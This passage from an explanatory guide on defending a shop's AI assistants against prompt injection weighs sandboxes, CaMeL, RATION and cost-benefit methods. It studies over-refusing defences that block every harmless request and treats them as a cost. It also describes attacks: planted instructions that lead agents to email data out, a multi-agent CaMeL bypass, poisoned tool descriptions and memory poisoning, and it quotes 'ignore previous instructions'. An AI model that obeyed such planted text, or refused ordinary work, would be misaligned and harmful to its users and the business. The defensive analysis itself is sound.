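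These two controls limit theft by email without relying on anyone to read drafts, and the shop can describe that limit. They don't stop the assistant from giving an employee a misleading summary. A destination list can also fail, as EchoLeak showed, when an approved address passes on what it receives.

### Sandboxes

Some features write and run their own programs, for example to analyse sales figures. A company can't list in advance everything a program might do, so it can run the program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with access only to the files and connections the company provides.

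Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that answers questions from a company's databases by writing Python programs. A planted instruction might make the agent write a program that damages the company's live systems or sends data to an outside server. Running the program in a sandbox that can't connect to those systems or to outside servers prevents both harms. The agent's answer can still leak data, though, for example in a chart of salaries. A malicious program can also explore the sandbox and learn how the company set it up.

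OpenAI warns against assuming that an agent's *harness*, the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools, is a sandbox. A harness may run commands directly on an employee's laptop. OpenAI also notes that an agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access can bypass the controls on its other tools.

### Two design patterns

All the controls so far restrict an existing feature. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and elsewhere instead propose six designs that restrict from the start what untrusted text can do. Their principle is that once a model has read such text, the text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, but think that agents built for one job can.

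In the *action-selector* pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results of those actions. Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot, "Where is my sofa? Also, list everyone else's orders." The model can send him a link to his last order, or direct him to the password or payment settings. It picks the first action, and ordinary software looks up the last order on the account he has logged in to and sends him the link. The model has no action that would list other people's orders, however persuasive his second request is.

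The customer can still trick the model into choosing the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe. A returns bot could use this pattern with the actions "refund", "refuse" and "ask an employee", but a customer who lies convincingly would still get a refund, so the shop would still need its limits. The pattern also makes the chatbot much less useful, because it can't help with anything its developers didn't foresee.

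The *map-reduce* pattern suits work that involves many documents. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files, instructions in a single malicious file could make it collect other documents and send them to a stranger. Instead, the software gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no when asked whether the file is an invoice. The software collects the files marked yes, and another model writes and sends the email.

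A malicious file can now only get itself marked as an invoice, which its author could also have done by sending a realistic fake. The last model must not read the files, though, because that would give the attacker a second chance. It needs only the yes-or-no answers, and ordinary software can attach the documents. The pattern protects the other files better than the company's money, because the accounts department may still pay the fake invoice.

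The shop could use the same idea for the staff assistant's saved notes. If the software loads a note only when the assistant is dealing with the customer whose email produced it, a false note can't affect anyone else.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten possible applications in this way. They reason about designs rather than measure attacks on finished products, so a company still has to check that its own software follows the design.

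### CaMeL

The staff assistant's work is harder to fit into these patterns because it has to read a stranger's text and then do something with it. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published CaMeL, an attempt to make such work safe. It builds on Willison's 2023 *dual LLM* pattern, in which one model plans and uses tools while a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

Willison traces what happens when a user asks the system to find Bob's address in the last email the user received and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

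First, the planning model turns the request into a short program. It receives the request and a description of the tools, but not the email. The program fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and sends a reminder to that address. The planning model has already written the reminder's subject and message.

CaMeL then runs the program. The quarantined model reads the email and returns something in the form of an email address, which the software stores without showing it to the planning model. If the email also says to forward the whole inbox, CaMeL doesn't do so, because the program contains no such step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside data may affect which planned branch the program takes but can't add a new one.

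This isn't enough by itself, because the email could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The reminder would then go to the wrong person even though the plan hadn't changed. Willison's original pattern had this weakness, which CaMeL addresses by tracking where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds further checks to CaMeL, describes two kinds of tag, one for a value's sources and one for who may read it. Values from the user are trusted, but values from tools may or may not be. For example, a calendar entry could be trusted if the user wrote it, but not if somebody else did.

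Before each action, ordinary code checks these tags against a rule. In Willison's example, the system may send an email only to a trusted recipient. Bob's address came from an email, so the system doesn't trust it automatically. If the address is already on the user's list of known addresses, the system sends the reminder. Otherwise it asks the user.

CaMeL can reliably enforce a rule, but somebody has to choose the right one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) illustrates CaMeL with a different rule, which requires an email's subject and body to be trusted but not its recipient. Under this rule, the reminder would pass even if an attacker had supplied the address, because the planning model wrote the text. That may be acceptable for a meeting reminder, but it would be a poor rule for confidential documents.

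The CaMeL paper acknowledges, in a passage Willison quotes, that prompt injection is not fully solved. Users have to write and maintain the rules, and frequent requests for approval can wear them out. Willison also worries about relying on users to manage the rules, and says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself despite two decades of working on application security.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including one of CaMeL's developers, built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. A user asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The first agent had a second search a database for the applicants' details, but the database also contained an instruction to email them to an outside address. The first agent then pasted the summary, which included that instruction,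 into its request for a third agent to message Julie. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it added a step to its plan and emailed the details out.

They fixed this by sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix, though the fix also reduced the number of tasks completed. The benchmark's attacks evidently seldom exploited the weakness, but an attacker who knows about it could target it.

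### RATION and risk budgets

CaMeL checks whether each action is allowed, whereas RATION, which Du and colleagues released in October 2026, also keeps count of what an agent has done and gives each task a kind of risk budget. The idea of basing access on an amount of acceptable risk goes back at least to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government.

Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and looks for explicit limits. A limit can be a permitted value (a named recipient), a maximum for one action ($200 per transfer) or a total (three emails). The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. RATION uses past attack-free runs in that category to set a list of permitted tools and separate thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outsider, and tokens used. By default, each threshold is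 the 95th percentile of those runs.

Ordinary code then checks each tool call before it happens. If the call breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the list, the code blocks it. If the call would take the agent over a threshold, the code holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and consider whether the action is necessary. The code then raises the threshold by half.

In Du and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to process a quote and email an acknowledgement to a named person. The quote contains instructions to email it to an "external auditor" and add the auditor to the company's system. RATION blocks the email because the user didn't name that recipient. The agent's attempts to add the auditor then take it over the threshold for changes, so RATION prompts the agent to reconsider, and it stops trying to add the auditor.

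If an agent reaches a threshold of 10 calls and still requests more, the threshold rises to 15, then to 22.5, and so on, so the thresholds don't give the shop a firm cap. Only the explicit limits and the tool list can limit a worst-case estimate. The explicit limits apply only if the user states them and a language model finds them in the request. If the model twice returns them in an invalid form, RATION continues without any explicit limits.

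Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the others. They also measured benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RATION | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
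| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

RATION did little harm to agents' performance in ordinary use. The five-point fall in benign utility on AgentDyn is well within the margin of error. Under attack, agents completed more of their users' tasks with RATION than without it on all four benchmarks. On DTap, for example, the share rose from 65.7% to 69.1%.

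DTap covers 14 kinds of work, and the results vary widely between them. In customer service, attack success fell from 40.6% to 4.0%, but in medical work it fell only from 48.5% to 39.4%, so the average would be a poor guide for a hospital.

Most of the improvement came from the simplest controls. When Du and colleagues switched the controls on one at a time in DTap's telecoms tasks, explicit limits cut attack success from 42.3% to 14.7%, and the tool list then cut it to 6.4%. The thresholds didn't reduce it further, though on AgentDyn they lowered it from 5.9% to 1.4%. A company without records of past runs could therefore get much of the benefit from limits and a short list of tools.

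Attackers who adapted to RATION did better. In the telecoms tasks, where they could try up to 200 times, their best method succeeded 15.7% of the time. The two methods that learned from feedback succeeded only by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, which Du and colleagues had assumed an attacker couldn't change. In one case, a false billing rule in a description made the agent report a bill of $75.89 as $80. RATION couldn't catch this because it checks actions, not whether answers are true. When the software restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

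All the authors list an affiliation with Perplexity, an AI search company, and some also list a university. They designed both the system and its tests, so an independent test would be more useful than another benchmark of their own. They have published the code, so others can run one.

Du and colleagues call RATION a proof of concept with several limitations. It measures only general quantities, so a bank or hospital would have to add its own. It has little to check if a tool accepts free-form commands. It also needs past runs that resemble future work. In the main tests, those runs came from the same benchmarks as the tasks. When the runs used invented requests instead, benign utility on ASB fell from 80.0% to 48.3%.

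RATION wouldn't replace the returns bot's daily limit. If 200 customers each made one false claim, each claim would look like a short, normal task and stay within its own budget. Only the payment software, which adds up refunds across all the tasks, would stop the refunds at £2,000.

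## Measuring what a defence costs in quality

The £2,000 daily limit caps what thieves can take through the returns bot, but it may also delay honest customers' refunds in the week after Christmas. Nearly every defence makes a feature worse for ordinary users in some way. The shop has to measure that effect on its own feature, because published figures for the same defence vary too much to replace a test.

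### Six kinds of cost

| Cost | What the shop can record |
|---|---|
| Tasks no longer completed | Share of ordinary emails for which the staff assistant drafts a usable reply, with and without the defence |
| False positives | Share of legitimate messages that the defence blocks |
| Delay | Time from request to finished reply, for a typical request and for the slowest 5% |
| Tokens | Tokens used for each completed task, including those the defence uses |
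| Users' time | Minutes that staff spend on approvals and customers spend rewording or waiting |
| Work moved to less protected tools | Share of emails that staff answer without the assistant, and what they use instead |

Tokens are on the list because suppliers usually charge for them.

The drawbacks of a defence overlap. If a filter blocks an email and an employee releases it an hour later, the shop has a false positive, a delay and a minute of lost staff time, but the customer still gets an answer. Recording each drawback separately is safer than adding them into one score, which could count the same problem three times.

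### Ten attacks in 100,000 messages

Suppose a filter on the shop's mailbox catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks only 1% of legitimate messages. Of the next 100,000 messages, 10 are attacks:

attacks stopped = 10 × 90% = 9

legitimate messages blocked = 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000

The filter blocks about 111 honest messages for each attack it stops. More generally, if a is the share of messages that are attacks, c the share of attacks the filter catches and f its false positive rate, then

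share of blocked messages that are attacks = ac / (ac + (1 − a)f)

About 0.9% of the messages the shop's filter blocks are attacks. A vendor who tests the same filter on 500 attacks and 500 ordinary messages will see it block 450 attacks and 5 ordinary messages, so about 99% of what it blocks is attacks. Both results are correct. They differ because attacks make up half of the vendor's test but a much smaller share of the shop's mail.

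Accuracy is even less helpful here. The filter classifies 99.0% of the 100,000 messages correctly, while a filter that never blocks anything would get 99.99% right.

Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would spare about 900 customers, whereas raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would stop one more attack. The higher catch rate could still be the better improvement, because the extra attack could be the one that empties the mailbox. But a shop that asks a vendor only about the catch rate won't learn the false positive rate, which its customers are more likely to notice.

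What happens to a blocked message also matters. If the filter deletes it, the customer gets no answer and may never learn why. If an employee spends two minutes checking each one, 1,009 messages take about 34 hours. Only about one in 112 will be an attack, so the employee may soon start releasing them unread, for the same reason that staff approve drafts unread.

False positives can do more harm in an agent than in a mailbox, because an agent may need to read several documents to finish one task. If a task involves five documents and a detector independently has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking each one, it will interfere with about 23% of such tasks (1 − 0.95^5).

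An early example comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports that false positives from AgentDojo's detector cut the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fall with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which completed 63.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, 40.6% with ProtectAI's detector and 43.3% with PIGuard. Adapted attacks beat PIGuard 28% of the time in AutoDojo's tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old now, but a detector of this kind is a separate program, so a shop that upgrades its model will keep the detector's false positives.

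### The same tasks with and without the defence

To measure lost tasks, the shop takes 400 emails at random from an ordinary month and removes any attacks. The assistant drafts two replies to each email, one with the defence on and one with it off. The model, the prompt, the tools and the copy of the mailbox stay the same. An employee then marks each reply as usable or not, without knowing which version produced it.

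Suppose 340 replies are usable without the defence and 324 with it. The team should look at how the individual emails changed, as well as at the totals. Say L = 24 emails lost a usable reply when the team switched the defence on, and G = 8 gained one. With n = 400 emails:

difference = (G − L) / n = (8 − 24) / 400 = −4 points

95% interval ≈ difference ± 1.96 × √(G + L − (G − L)²/n) / n = −4 ± 2.7 points

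The defence probably lowers quality by 1.3 to 6.7 points. If the shop had tested the two versions on different sets of 400 emails, the uncertainty would have been about ±5.2 points, and it couldn't have ruled out that the defence had no effect on quality. Testing both versions on the same emails removes the chance that one got easier emails than the other.

The shop should also repeat the test, because a model may answer the same email differently each time. It could run each version three times on every email and count an email as a success if at least two replies are usable. This reduces the noise from the model, but the sample is still only 400 emails.

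A sample of 400 messages is too small to measure how often rare false positives occur. Even if the filter blocks none of them, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.75%, or 750 blocked messages in 100,000. It is better to run the filter on live mail for a few weeks without blocking anything, record what it would have blocked, and have somebody read the list. Customers lose no mail during this trial, but they get no protection from the filter either.

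The team should add some legitimate messages that look like attacks, since a random sample may contain only one or two, and report the results for them separately. For example, "Please ignore my previous email and send the parcel to my office" is an ordinary customer request, but it resembles a well-known injection.

### A test of four memory defences

Bhowmik ran a test of this kind on four defences against *memory poisoning*, in which an attacker plants text that an agent saves and later treats as fact. The staff assistant's saved notes are vulnerable to this. The test contained no attacks because it was meant to measure how much the defences reduced quality in ordinary use.

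Bhowmik tested four defences on an agent that read the first 150 messages of each of five long conversations and then answered 255 questions about them from memory. One defence searched each message for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Another blocked messages that didn't come from the user. A third used a model to check whether each message looked suspicious before the agent saved anything from it. The last, a *reranker*, used a model to decide whether to trust each saved memory when the agent retrieved it. Bhowmik ran each version three times with the same model, memory software, prompts and grader.

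None of the four defences measurably reduced the share of correct answers. The uncertainty ranged from ±2.4 to ±4.6 points, so a real drop of one or two points could have gone undetected. Using all four together increased the number of tokens by 4.5%.

The accuracy figures don't show that the reranker withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions, although none of the memories was malicious. An annotator checked 50 of these decisions and found that 26 had removed something relevant to the question. The agent answered wrongly with the reranker but correctly without it in only three of those 26 cases. But a shop could get a complaint because of a single missing note, such as a reminder that a customer is deaf and can't take phone calls. It should therefore count what a defence withholds as well as the answers that change.

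The study also shows how easily chance can look like a result. The first two defences never blocked anything, yet on one conversation the agent scored six points higher with one of them and nine points higher with the other. A team that ran a single short test might have concluded that the defence improved the product.

An earlier version of the study found that the reranker lowered quality by 4.4 points. But Bhowmik had used one model to test the reranker and another to test the system without a defence, and a later check attributed 2.9 of those points to the change of model. Companies can easily make the same mistake by upgrading a model in the same week they add a filter. If customers then complain, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

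These were simple versions of each defence, and little in the conversations would have triggered them. The defence that checks where a message came from couldn't have blocked anything, because the conversations didn't record that. A mailbox full of forwarded emails would be a harder test.

### When refusing looks efficient

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences against jailbreaks on two small models. They used 250 harmless prompts to measure how often each defence refused honest users, and 200 harmful ones to measure how often it failed to refuse. These are some of the results for the harmless prompts, along with the response times:

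| Defence | Refused, Qwen3.5-4B | Refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Response time, Qwen3.5-4B | Response time, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 8.0% | 72 s | 14 s |
| Self-Reminder | 4.8% | 22.0% | 67 s | 15 s |
| Erase-and-Check | 2.8% | 46.8% | 86 s | 19 s |
| SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 825 s | 59 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 71 s | 14 s |

Prompt Guard and another defence, Robust Aligned, refused every harmless prompt on both models and stopped every harmful one. A test that included only attacks would therefore have given them a perfect score. A result this extreme is a good reason to check a filter's settings before judging the product, but the team will see it only by testing harmless prompts too.

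Erase-and-Check, which repeatedly removes pieces of a prompt and checks what is left, caused almost no extra refusals on one model but refused nearly half of the harmless prompts on the other. SmoothLLM, which tests random variations of a prompt, made responses about eleven times slower on Qwen and four times slower on Llama. The shop therefore can't assume that refusal rates or slowdowns measured for a defence on one model will apply to the model it rents.

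Prompt Guard appears efficient in this test. It used about 139 tokens per prompt on Qwen, compared with 2,286 without a defence, because a refusal is short. Mia and colleagues warn that very restrictive defences use few resources partly because they end harmless requests instead of completing them.

The same illusion can arise with agents. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent defended by Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, took only 79% as long as the undefended agent. But it completed fewer than 30% of the ordinary tasks, and Wang and colleagues attribute the speed to tasks that Progent stopped early. With Melon and Task Shield, two defences that use extra model calls to supervise the agent, it took about 1.9 and 3.1 times as long as it did undefended.

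The team can avoid this illusion by dividing total time and tokens by the number of tasks completed. If a defence halves the tokens per attempt but also halves the number of successes, the tokens used per completed task stay the same.

### When the next step depends on what the model reads

An employee may tell the staff assistant, "If she bought it less than 30 days ago, offer her a refund. Otherwise send her the repair form." The assistant can't decide what to do until it has read the customer's email and order. Wang and colleagues call these *context-dependent tasks*. They include choosing between branches, copying an account number from a document, finding the cheapest of several offers, and following instructions in a file at the user's request.

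Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 defences against prompt injection and judged that 34 could not handle tasks where the agent's actions should depend on what it reads. Many of these defences let only the user's request decide what the agent does. That stops an attacker's email from steering the agent, but it also stops an honest customer's email from steering it when the employee wants it to. They based this count on reading how the defences work, and tested only eight themselves.

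They also found that the five benchmarks they examined contain few or no tasks of this kind, because the user's prompt usually spells out the whole job. A defence that ignores everything except the prompt can therefore do well on these benchmarks but badly in an office. The shop's own sample is likely to be more demanding, because nearly every decision in a task like "deal with this email" depends on the email's contents.

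*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) shows in detail what a strict defence can lose. Before CapLite's model reads any outside text, it must commit to a list of the changes it will make, such as sending a message or paying a bill. Ordinary code then allows a change only if the user's request states who or what the change affects, including any recipient, amount or destination. If the recipient's address appears only in an email, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

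They compared it with other defences on AgentDojo, averaging the results over 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0.0% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |

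CapLite stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. In 43% of the failures, the plan left out a change that the task needed, because the model had to plan before it could look at anything. In another 38%, the agent made all the changes it had planned, or answered a question that required none, and still got the task wrong. Only about a tenth of the failures came from requests for confirmation, which counted as failures because nobody was there to answer. Some of those tasks would succeed if an employee answered.

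CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The small models often wrote planning programs that wouldn't run, and each attempt to repair one required another call to the model.

Despite its low token count, CapLite doesn't use fewer tokens per completed task than having no defence. Over all the runs in this test, with and without attacks, the figures work out at about 55,000 tokens per completed task with no defence, 59,000 with CapLite and 350,000 with CaMeL.

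### Why papers disagree about the same defence

Wen and colleagues also tested several of these defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. The two sets of results for ordinary tasks look like this:

| Defence | Xu and colleagues, 15 models | Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 63.5% |
| Progent | 43.8% | 63.4% |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 30.0% |

Progent barely reduced quality in one paper but reduced it by more than 15 points in the other. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the agent could not do most of its work with Progent in place, even though they also used GPT-4o-mini.

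Part of the difference comes from the models. Progent and DRIFT have the agent's own model write the rules that the software enforces, and a weaker model may write rules that block what the user wants. CaMeL's results also depend heavily on the model. Xu and colleagues found that, under attack, it completed 7.3% of tasks with one model and 55.5% with another. A shop that rents a much larger model could do better than any of these averages.

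Wang and colleagues used tasks they had written to be context-dependent, so a defence that follows only the user's request will do worse on them than on AgentDojo.

Progent and CaMeL are ways of enforcing a policy, so their effect on quality also depends on the policy chosen. A strict policy will block more legitimate work than a loose one. Researchers must also decide how to score a task when the defence asks the user a question. If they count every question as a failure, as Xu and colleagues did for CapLite, the defence scores lower than it would if a helpful user answered.

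Finally, researchers often compare rival defences with their own. Xu and colleagues promote CapLite, while Wen and colleagues promote AgentSys, which gives each tool's output to a separate worker agent and passes back only the fields that the main agent requested. Both groups conclude that their own design offers the best balance. This needn't involve dishonesty, because researchers know their own system and fix its faults as they appear, but have less reason to spend weeks getting the best out of somebody else's. Xu and colleagues kept their rivals' methods and prompts but tested them mostly on small models, although those defences were designed mainly for large ones.

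Small differences are especially suspect. Wen and colleagues report that AgentSys raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 63.5% to 64.4%. AgentDojo has 97 such tasks, so the gain of 0.9 percentage points amounts to less than one task.

The results for CaMeL are more informative because they agree. Two groups, using different models and each promoting a different rival defence, found that CaMeL lost more than half of the ordinary tasks an undefended agent could complete. The shop should expect a large drop in completed tasks with CaMeL and test it carefully before adopting it. The published figures for Progent don't settle how much quality it loses, and the shop would learn more from a day of testing on its own emails than from another paper.

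### Users' time

Tests like these usually leave out the time people spend on security. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally. The advice protects them from the direct harm of attacks, but the effort of following it is a much larger indirect burden. He calls most of this advice a "poor cost-benefit tradeoff", in a line quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Rational Ignorance* (2009), and says people reject it for that reason.

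Passwords show how the effort adds up. Herley noted that the average internet user had about 25 accounts with passwords. Suppose an expert advises changing each password every three months, and each change takes two minutes. That is 100 changes a year, or three hours and 20 minutes. For someone who values an hour at £15, the advice costs £50 a year, so it is worth following only if it prevents an average loss of more than £50 per person each year. An expert who thinks only of the two minutes per change may overlook the yearly total.

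The same calculation works for the staff assistant. Employees approve 37,500 drafts a year. If they spend 20 seconds on each, the shop pays for about 208 hours, or £3,125 at £15 an hour. If they read each draft properly for a minute, it pays for 625 hours, or £9,375. The shop has to assume the same reading speed when it estimates the protection, because careful reading is safer than a glance.

Herley's argument applies less neatly to a company than to a person at home. The employee spends the time, but the customers suffer if someone steals their messages. A check that seems pointless to the employee can therefore be worthwhile overall. She may still avoid it because she has 150 drafts to approve before she can go home.

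Employees can avoid a defence by not using the assistant. An employee who finds the assistant slow and restrictive might paste a customer's email into a free chatbot on her phone, where none of the shop's controls apply. The assistant's records would then look better, with fewer complaints and blocked messages, because employees were doing the awkward work elsewhere.

The shop can check for this by comparing the number of replies sent from the mailbox with the number the assistant drafted, before and after adding a defence. If staff used to write 10% of replies without the assistant and now write 30%, a manager should ask them why and what they use instead. They are more likely to answer honestly if the manager makes clear that the purpose is to evaluate the defence rather than the staff.

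## Choosing the defence

The shop can now set what each defence would save against what it would cost. Its rule has two parts:

1. *The ceiling.* Rule out any design whose worst realistic harm would be intolerable, however unlikely that harm is.
2. *The cost test.* Among the remaining designs, add a defence only while the expected annual loss it removes exceeds its yearly cost.

The *expected annual loss* is how many harmful events the shop expects in a year, multiplied by the loss per event.

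The owners should set the ceiling before they look at any designs, because a team that has already built a feature tends to find its worst case tolerable. Suppose they decide that the shop could survive a single loss of £50,000 but not much more. They also treat a serious harm with no known limit as above the ceiling.

British safety regulation has a similar structure. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, covers sites such as chemical plants and describes three regions of risk. Some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and a company may run those in between only if it has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

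HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition of "reasonably practicable" from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE also quotes the principle that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

HSE's approach is stricter than the cost test. A defence that costs £1,100 a year and removes £1,000 of expected loss fails the cost test, but HSE's approach would still require it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The cost test is suitable when the shop would lose its own money, but HSE's approach is the better model if a feature could injure somebody.

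### The returns bot

A wave of false claims could cost the shop £24,000 in the worst realistic case. That is below the ceiling, so the team moves on to the cost test. The head of customer service guessed that a refund trick would spread about once every two years:

0.5 × £24,000 = £12,000 a year

With the £2,000 daily limit, the same wave would cost at most £6,000:

0.5 × £6,000 = £3,000 a year

The limit therefore removes £9,000 of expected loss a year. It also delays some honest refunds. The team expects this to happen on five busy days a year, with about 30 refunds waiting each day, and prices each delay at £5 for the extra staff time and the customer's annoyance:

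5 × 30 × £5 = £750 a year

The limit saves twelve times what it costs, so the shop adopts it.

Next the team considers a filter that refuses suspicious claims. It assumes that the filter would halve the remaining loss, which is generous, because customers can copy any story that gets through. That would save £1,500 a year. But the bot handles 200,000 chats a year, and the filter wrongly refuses 1% of them. Each wrong refusal costs about £3 in staff time and lost sales:

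200,000 × 1% × £3 = £6,000 a year

The shop rejects the filter. It would also reject one that caught more thieves but wrongly refused as many customers, because even catching every thief would save only the remaining £3,000.

The answer can depend on which defence a team looks at first. Without the limit, the filter would save £6,000 and cost £6,000, so somebody could have argued for it. Comparing whole sets of defences avoids this problem:

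| Defences | Expected annual loss | Yearly cost of defences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £12,000 | £0 | £12,000 |
| Filter only | £6,000 | £6,000 | £12,000 |
| Limit only | £3,000 | £750 | £3,750 |
| Both | £1,500 | £6,750 | £8,250 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi also compare sets of defences for their healthcare assistant. One set makes it harder for an attacker to gain a foothold, one starts with guardrails around the model, and one combines the two. They use simple cost levels instead of exact prices, which would suit a company that can't price everything. But their scores measure how easily an attacker could exploit each path, so the company would still have to consider the size of the loss.

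The shop's figures cover only waves of false claims, but the filter might also catch customers who cheat on their own. To close the £4,500 gap between its cost and its savings, the filter would have to stop about 113 more £40 false claims a year, or roughly two a week. If the refund records suggest there are that many, the shop should reconsider.

### Break-even points

The weakest number in this calculation is the one episode every two years. The team can rely on it less by working out how often an episode would have to happen for a defence to pay for itself:

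break-even frequency = yearly cost / loss removed per episode

The limit costs £750 a year and cuts the loss from each episode by £18,000, so it breaks even at one episode every 24 years. The filter costs £6,000 a year and, with the limit already in place, cuts the loss by a further £3,000 per episode, so it breaks even at two episodes a year.

The head of customer service put the plausible frequency between once a decade and twice a year. The limit pays for itself even at once a decade, while the filter only breaks even at twice a year, so the shop can decide on both without agreeing on an exact frequency.

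The team can test its other guesses in the same way. The limit would be worth having if each delayed refund cost less than £60. The filter would be worth having if each wrong refusal cost less than 75p, or if it wrongly refused fewer than 0.25% of chats. A vendor who could show a wrong-refusal rate of 0.1% on the shop's own chats would change the decision.

Assuming that every episode is as large as the worst realistic case favours the limit. Many episodes may have only 50 false claims a day, which would only just reach £2,000, so the limit would save nothing. But even if only one episode in ten were as large as the worst realistic case, the shop would face a large one every 20 years, which is still more often than once in 24.

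The limit also means the shop relies less on its guesses when it applies the ceiling. A wave of 600 false claims a day would take the loss above £50,000 within three days without the limit, whereas with it the loss would stay well below the ceiling even if nobody noticed for ten days.

### The product bot

The product bot has access to little, but someone could still send it long questions just to cost the shop money. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists these *denial-of-wallet* attacks among the threats to a system's availability.

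Suppose a script sends the shop's bot one question a second over a three-day holiday weekend. At 5p an answer, the bill comes to £12,960. The bot normally costs £20 a day, and £60 on the busiest day of the year, so the shop can cap its spending at £100 a day without affecting honest customers. The same attack would then cost £300. The bot would be unavailable for most of the weekend, but customers could still read the product pages.

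The bot can also make promises in the shop's name, as Air Canada's chatbot did. If it wrongly offered free returns on furniture and 300 customers relied on this, the shop would lose £25 per customer, or £7,500 in total.

To reduce this risk, ordinary software can insert prices and return terms from the shop's database, so that the model never writes them. A filter can also look for phrases such as "we guarantee" and replace any answer that contains them with a link to the shop's terms. It will miss some promises and block some harmless answers. The team guesses that the two measures together would prevent 80% of the loss and spoil 500 good answers a year, at a cost of £1 each.

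Finally, the team considers a broad filter against offensive and dangerous requests. It would refuse 2% of 100,000 honest questions a year, and each refusal would also cost £1.

| Defence | How often the team expects the harm | Loss removed per year | Yearly cost | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 daily spending limit | Once in 5 years | £2,532 | £50 of staff time | Once in about 250 years |
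| Check on promises | Once in 3 years | £2,000 | £500 | Once in 12 years |
| Broad content filter | Not estimated | Almost none | £2,000 | None in money |

The shop adopts the spending limit and the check on promises. The content filter would mainly prevent embarrassment. A manager can decide whether that is worth £2,000 a year and 2,000 unanswered customers, but for this shop it probably isn't.

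### The staff assistant

The cost test could lead to a dangerous decision about the staff assistant. Theft of the whole mailbox would cost the shop at least £60,000. At 2.2 successful attacks a year, almost any defence would be worth buying. But the team's lowest guesses gave one success in 500 years, an expected loss of only £120 a year. A manager who wanted to launch quickly could choose those guesses, and nobody could disprove them.

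The £60,000 theft is already above the £50,000 ceiling, and the shop can't undo it. The shop therefore can't let the assistant both search the whole mailbox and send email to anyone without supervision, whatever the odds of an attack.

The shop can restrict what the assistant sends or require an employee's approval. The table covers the case where the shop has already stopped the assistant's window from loading images and moved the password-reset links elsewhere.

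| Design | What an attacker could get by email | Yearly cost | Below the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches everything, sends to anyone | The whole mailbox | £0 | No |
| Same, but staff glance at each draft for 20 seconds | The whole mailbox, if they miss a bad draft | £3,125 | No |
| Same, but staff read each draft for a minute | The whole mailbox, if they miss a bad draft | £9,375 | Only if they keep reading carefully |
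| Searches only the sender's messages, replies only to the address on record | The sender's own messages | £2,125 | Yes |

The last design costs money because the assistant writes fewer usable replies when it can see less. If 4 in every 100 usable replies are lost, staff have to write another 1,500 a year, which takes 100 hours at four minutes each. An employee also has to check and send replies to the roughly ten emails a day that come from addresses not in the shop's records. At a minute each, that takes about 42 hours a year. At £15 an hour, the total is about £2,125 a year.

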